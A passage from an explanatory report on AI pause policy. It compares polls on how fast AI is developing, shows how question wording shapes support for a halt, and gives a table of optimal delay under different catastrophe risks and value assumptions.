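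The polls agree less about who is worried. About three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans answered "too fast" in the AP-NORC poll, while YouGov found 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60, but in YouGov's poll younger adults were slightly more likely than older adults to be content with the pace.

None of these answers shows support for a halt. People who think AI is developing too fast may want it to slow down rather than stop, and the poll's main question didn't ask about stopping. The other answers suggest support for supervision. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Around half said the same about promoting technological innovation, which a halt would restrict. In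 the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

Poll results on AI depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries such as China. The poll offered careful development as the alternative to speed, so it measured opposition to racing rather than support for a halt. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* covers a 2024 poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution. The institute's director said that voters did not see stopping AI development as an option and overwhelmingly preferred development with guardrails.

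Surveys in 2023 that asked directly about a pause found 51% to 61% in favour, and some specified a six-month pause. These results suggest that a government proposing a short pause could win majority support. They don't show that people would accept a ten-year halt, or inspections of private computers, after hearing what either would involve.

### Disagreements about facts and values

Several of these disputes are factual, though nobody can settle them yet. Lifland and Amodei disagree about how quickly researchers can make powerful systems safe. Bostrom's case for waiting until a dangerous system exists depends on whether research on that system would progress as fast as he assumes. Another factual question is how far developers could catch up after a halt, and the answer might become clearer if one of them stopped for a year.

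Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. One is how to compare permanent authoritarian rule with human extinction. Another is how much privacy and scientific freedom people should give up to make an uncertain catastrophe less likely. The rule for what to do when evidence is unclear also depends partly on values, because it determines whether a government should risk delaying AI unnecessarily or exposing people to avoidable danger.

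The largest difference in values may be about whose lives count. Bostrom's calculation covers people alive today. Carlsmith gives great weight to future generations, for whom a year's delay matters mainly because something else might destroy civilisation in the meantime, a danger he puts at about 0.1% a year. Binder (2021) compares risks in much the same way in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, where waiting is better for as long as safety research removes danger faster than other threats add it. The table applies both ways of counting to the same case, assuming that research reduces the danger from AI by a tenth each year and that safe superintelligence would end the other threats.

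| Chance of catastrophe now | Best delay, counting years of life for people alive today | Best delay, counting humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 7 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 38 years |

At a 20% risk, two people who agree on every fact but hold different values could differ by 28 years about how long to wait. The size of the risk matters as much as values. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival would wait 29 years at a 20% risk but seven months at a 1% risk. Carlsmith criticises advocates who treat a halt as worthwhile at a risk of 1% or less without asking how quickly research is reducing that risk. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. The long delays in the table assume a perfect halt and decades of steady research.
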